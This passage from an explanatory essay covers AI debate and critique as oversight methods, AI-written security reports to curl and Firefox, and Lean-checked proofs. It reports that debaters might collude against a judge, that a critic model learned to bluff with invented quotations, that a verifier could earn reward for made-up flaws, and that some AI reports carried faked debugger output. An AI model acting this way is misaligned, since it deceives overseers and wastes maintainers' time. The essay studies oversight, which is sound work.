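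All these results depend on debaters who really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studied how debate changes with the strength of the judge and the debaters, cautions that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

### Accepting an answer only if the best critique fails

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested two-step debate, the level-two method in which the judge accepts an answer only if the critique of it fails. They used pairs of summaries, one honest and one written to mislead. They therefore knew which summary was better without relying on anyone to find the flaw. Their largest model played both critic and judge:

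1. The critic wrote N critiques of each summary.
2. The judge gave every critique a helpfulness score, its estimate of the probability that a person would find the critique valid and helpful.
3. The highest of these scores counted against the summary.
4. The method picked the summary with the lower score against it.

For comparison, the same model read each summary and directly estimated the probability that it contained a flaw.

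The two-step method improved as N grew, but it never matched the direct ratings and appeared to level off below them. Saunders and colleagues concluded that a simple two-step debate would probably work less well for this task than training on people's direct ratings. In another comparison, they had suspected that recognizing careless writers helped the direct ratings, but that explanation is less likely here because the same person wrote both summaries in a pair.

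One explanation they offered is that the judge rewarded nitpicking. Its score measured whether a critique was valid, not how serious the flaw was. In one of their published examples, a critique saying that "principals" should be "principles" scored 0.73 out of 1. With enough searching, a critic can find a similarly minor flaw in almost any summary.

Suppose each critique has a 40% chance of scoring high if the summary is misleading and a 10% chance if it is honest, and the method tosses a coin when both summaries or neither have a high-scoring critique. With one critique per summary, it picks the honest one 65% of the time. With four critiques this rises to 76%, but with sixteen it falls to 59%, because 81% of honest summaries now also have a high-scoring critique. Saunders and colleagues' results leveled off rather than falling, but nitpicks could have limited accuracy in the same way. They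 suggested training the judge to score how severe a flaw is.

They also suspected that direct rating was unusually easy in this case. The model had learned to rate summaries from people's labels, and the errors in those labels may have been random rather than systematic. If careless labelers miss a certain kind of flaw 40% of the time at random, most labels are still right, and a model with enough data can learn to recognize the flaw. But if nearly everyone misses it, the model learns to miss it too, though a critic might still point it out. Two-step debate should therefore help more where people's unaided judgements are systematically wrong.

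Saunders and colleagues proposed comparing critiques with direct ratings on 2QBF, a problem that is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The answer sets some of a formula's variables, and the critique sets the rest. Even a small model could learn to check a critique, but rating an answer directly would mean searching through every possible critique, so direct ratings should lose their advantage. However, the critic would face the same search and might fail too.

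The later studies of AI judges used reading, code, puzzles and mathematics instead. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used much better models to search for strong critiques. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. The researchers then chose the answers that a weaker judge rated highest.

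On programming problems, choosing from more answers in this way raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Showing the judge one ordinary critique of each answer fixed this. Using the most damaging of ten critiques made no clear further difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. To save money, the researchers had turned off the debaters' private reasoning. As a result, critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them.

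### Checking the critiques of proofs

To address the problem of false critiques, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to find errors in mathematical proofs and another to check whether the errors were real. Li and colleagues describe this as "debate-like", since the second model critiques the first model's critique.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these as 1 if the proof was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and give it a score. If the experts' score was s and the verifier's was s′, a properly formatted response earned

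1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 earns the full reward even if it has made up every problem on its list. So experts also scored the verifier's lists, according to whether the problems were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score m:

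(1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

A verifier that gives the right score for an imaginary reason now earns nothing if the meta-verifier notices.

On proofs held back from training, the second check raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. This improvement may be overstated, because the meta-verifier measured it and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from the meta-verifier.

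In the NP analogy, the meta-verifier corresponds to the judge V. It decides whether a critique of a finished proof is valid, and nobody replies to it. The scheme therefore checks the critic without adding another alternation of "there exists" and "for all".

Removing false alarms can help a system find more real errors, because it can then check each proof many times for subtle flaws without rejecting nearly every correct proof. Suppose a verifier examines a correct proof 64 times and has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. It then raises at least one false alarm on 96% of correct proofs. If a second check catches nine-tenths of the false alarms, that figure falls to 27%.

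Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyzed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checked every analysis that reported a problem. A proof received the lowest score from any analysis if a majority of the meta-verifier's checks upheld enough of the analyses that gave that score. It received 1 if no reported problem held up. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and they found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. By then, one model had learned both jobs, so an error it could not recognize in either role could still get through.

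The second check also helped train the model that wrote the proofs. When asked to assess its own work, this model had tended to call a proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate self-assessment. With a sound explanation of its self-assessment, the model earns:

| Score the proof deserves | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
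|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw therefore earns a higher reward than hiding it, and fixing the flaw earns the highest reward. The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results come from the complete system, so they do not show how much the second check contributed.

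### What a rebuttal adds

A rebuttal lets the solver answer the critic, which in theory moves a debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found no benefit from adding a rebuttal with its normal judge either. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to bluff, often by inventing quotations, and easily swayed the judge. Adding a rebuttal made the weakened judge more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique.

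Arcadia Alignment's judge was similarly limited because it gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles, even compared with giving the solver more room to think. On formal proofs, rebuttals lowered accuracy, and extra thinking worked better than debate.

Explaining these gains doesn't require a higher level of the hierarchy, because a single critique can already prove the flaws in these tasks. It can give an input on which a wrong program fails, or refute a wrong answer to a competition problem with a short correct solution. On such tasks, a rebuttal can help the judge reject a false critique or understand a true one. To test whether a rebuttal also lets a judge decide new kinds of questions, researchers would need flaws that a single critique cannot prove, like the network weakness that no patch repairs.

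## What bug reports and machine-checked proofs show in practice

In the experiments, researchers decided how many critiques each judge would see, and many paid the judges for their time. Maintainers of open-source software can't control how many reports of security flaws they receive, because anyone can send one, and they have to look at each report in case it is true.

A security report is a critique of a program. The best reports include a reproducer, an input or short script that the maintainer can run to trigger the flaw. Without one, the maintainer has to follow a prose argument about what the code does. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet with an estimated 30 billion installations, have described their experience with both kinds of report.

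### Reports that somebody has to read

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-written text. Only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Three or four people worked on each report, spending 30 minutes to three hours each. At that rate, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability. Some of its seven members had only about three hours a week for curl.

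One report from May 2025 seemed to come with a certificate. As Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI*, it included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. The output was fake, and the function named in the report did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he "wasted far too much time" on it. Searching the code for the function's name would have exposed the fake in seconds. A judge is protected only by checks it carries out itself, and the debugger output was only a record of a check that someone else had supposedly done.

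Stenberg first tried to filter reports by who wrote them. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed some of them publicly, which helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards, which had ranged from $500 to $10,000. Stenberg estimated that by then the share of reports that described real flaws had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

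### Accurate reports in large numbers

The false reports stopped soon after. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that since March the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, although almost every report now involved AI. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

When asked what had caused the change, Stenberg, posting online as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had ended its rewards a few weeks earlier and had briefly left the platform that handled its reports. The other projects' experience supports his explanation, but he learned of it through what he called an unscientific poll. Poor reports also remained a problem elsewhere. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes a freeze of Google's program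 after a flood of poorly researched AI-written reports.

Better reports did not reduce the workload of curl's maintainers. By late May the maintainers were receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Daniel Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg called this possibly their best decision in a long while.

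An accurate report can take longer to handle than a false one, because maintainers have to work out how serious the flaw is and which versions it affects. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, estimated that this takes hours to days per report. He also quoted a calculation by the company Contrast Security about an AI scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If a security engineer spent 30 minutes on each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

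Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, estimated that cheap AI had increased both good and bad submissions about tenfold. If so, the share of good reports is unchanged, but the same number of readers has about ten times as much to read.

### What a reproducer proves

Mozilla had a better experience with AI-written reports in early 2026. Anthropic used Claude to search Firefox's code and sent Mozilla small test cases that triggered the bugs. Mozilla's engineers could quickly confirm each bug and began releasing fixes within hours, according to *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. Anthropic had at first checked its findings by hand, but a Mozilla researcher encouraged it to send them all in bulk without validating each one. The critic doesn't need to be careful when the judge can check its reports this easily.

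Curl later received two batches of findings from Anthropic's models. Stenberg described them in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The table compares what the maintainers of each project decided.

| Findings | Total | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2026 | 112 | 22 | 90 | 0 |
| curl, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| curl, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

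Anthropic's system labeled all 50 curl findings as vulnerabilities. The 45 from November came with reproducers, and 41 of them identified real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Curl had recently raised those standards, which probably lowered the count. One finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

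A reproducer proves that a program behaves in a certain way, but not that the behavior endangers anyone. Stenberg complains that AI systems find strange combinations of curl's options that no real application is likely to use. The three false alarms in May concerned behavior that curl's documentation already described. Running the program would not have exposed these mistakes, because the AI system was wrong about what curl was supposed to do.

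When a testing tool reports certain memory errors, Mozilla rates the bug as high severity without working out whether an attacker could exploit it. This rule may overrate some bugs, but it automates most of the assessment. It suits a browser because any website can supply the input that triggers the error.

In Mozilla's earlier trials, older AI models only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla then built a system in which a model suspects a bug, writes a test case and runs it. The system discards any suspicion the test doesn't confirm. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. A single AI model found 271 of them. Automatic checking removed false reports but left a great deal of work, and more than 100 people contributed code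 to the effort.

### A queue of 38,000 findings

Anthropic has run the same kind of search across hundreds of open-source projects, and most of its findings are still waiting for someone to check them. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
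| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, including bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside review. It says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report findings.

The AI models were less reliable about severity. Several weeks earlier, Garrity (2026) had checked Anthropic's public records for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, whose employer sells information about vulnerabilities, also counted more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202).

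Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that outsiders can now help a project sort real flaws from false ones only if its maintainers already trust them. Maintainers can run the same AI models themselves, so a stranger's report is worth about as much to them as raw AI output. In principle, a critic's identity should not matter to a judge who can check the critique, but checking these reports takes so long that trust in the author matters again.

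One remedy is for someone else to check the AI's findings before they reach maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This saves the maintainers time, but someone still has to spend time checking the findings.

### A proof that Lean accepts

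In mathematics, a program can do more of the judge's work. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a program that checks each step against fixed logical rules. The formal statement is the input, the proof is the certificate, and Lean is V. Unlike a reproducer, which shows that a program is wrong, a Lean proof shows that a statement is right. Lean can accept a false statement only if the checking software or the computer malfunctions, or if the proof relies on a false extra assumption. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses, so people can look for unexpected ones.

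OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied Lean proofs when they refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic reported that an internal model had found the core of its algorithm without human input. Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, which matters because a reader might reasonably distrust a long argument from a model. Within days, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that he had not verified OpenAI's proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false.

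### Checking the statement

Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, so people still have to confirm that this statement says what they meant. To refute the exponential-time hypothesis, someone must prove that

for every c > 0, there exists an algorithm that, for every large enough n, solves 3-SAT with n variables in fewer than 2^(cn) steps.

Suppose someone wrote the formal version with two phrases in the wrong order:

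for every c > 0 and every large enough n, there exists an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in fewer than 2^(cn) steps.

This second statement is easy to prove because it allows a different algorithm for each n. If we ignore repeated clauses, there are finitely many formulas with n variables, so a program for that n could contain a table of all the answers. The table would be enormous, but looking up an answer would take little longer than reading the formula. Lean would accept a correct proof of this statement, even though the statement has no bearing on the hypothesis.

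In OpenAI's release, the formal Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker limit on the algorithm's running time than the paper does. Either limit refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who quotes the paper's limit relies on an argument that the Lean proof does not fully cover. One reader of Fortnow's post remembered seeing several different limits and asked whether there were "a lot of simpler versions around".

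### Understanding the result

A person can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. The page for Anthropic's paper describes the text as primarily AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon published their own proofs, aiming for simplicity rather than the fastest algorithm. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had introduced the hypothesis, and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof.

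Such work has practical uses. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithms. For example, if it were true, finding k people who all know one another in a large network would take roughly as much work as trying every group of k. Fortnow points out that these conclusions could still be true even though the hypothesis is false. The Lean proof does not settle which of them are true, and people who understand the new method are better placed to find out.

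### One statement or 45 reports

In both fields, a program can confirm part of a claim and a person has to judge the rest. The person's share is much smaller in mathematics. Once experts agree that a formal statement is the right one, Lean can check a proof of any length against it. With curl, the maintainers had to judge separately whether each of the 45 findings in November put anyone at risk, and this took them days.

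Critics also miss flaws. The AI scan in May found one vulnerability in curl. The project's total number of vulnerabilities for the year then rose from about 30 in late May to 81 by November, including a high-severity one announced in October. Some of these flaws may have entered the code after the scan, but Stenberg expected at the time that more would turn up.

These cases probably make checking look easier than it usually is. Anthropic chose Firefox partly because its engineers knew the code well, and Mozilla could build on testing systems it already had. Curl's troubles are well known because Stenberg writes about them often. Nobody has run a randomized comparison of similar reports with and without reproducers, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the improvement. Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of using them.

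Crashes and formal proofs are also among the easiest claims for a program to check, which is one reason people use AI systems to produce them. Judging the 36 ordinary bugs in curl's November batch was more like judging whether a summary is fair, because a person had to decide whether each bug mattered.
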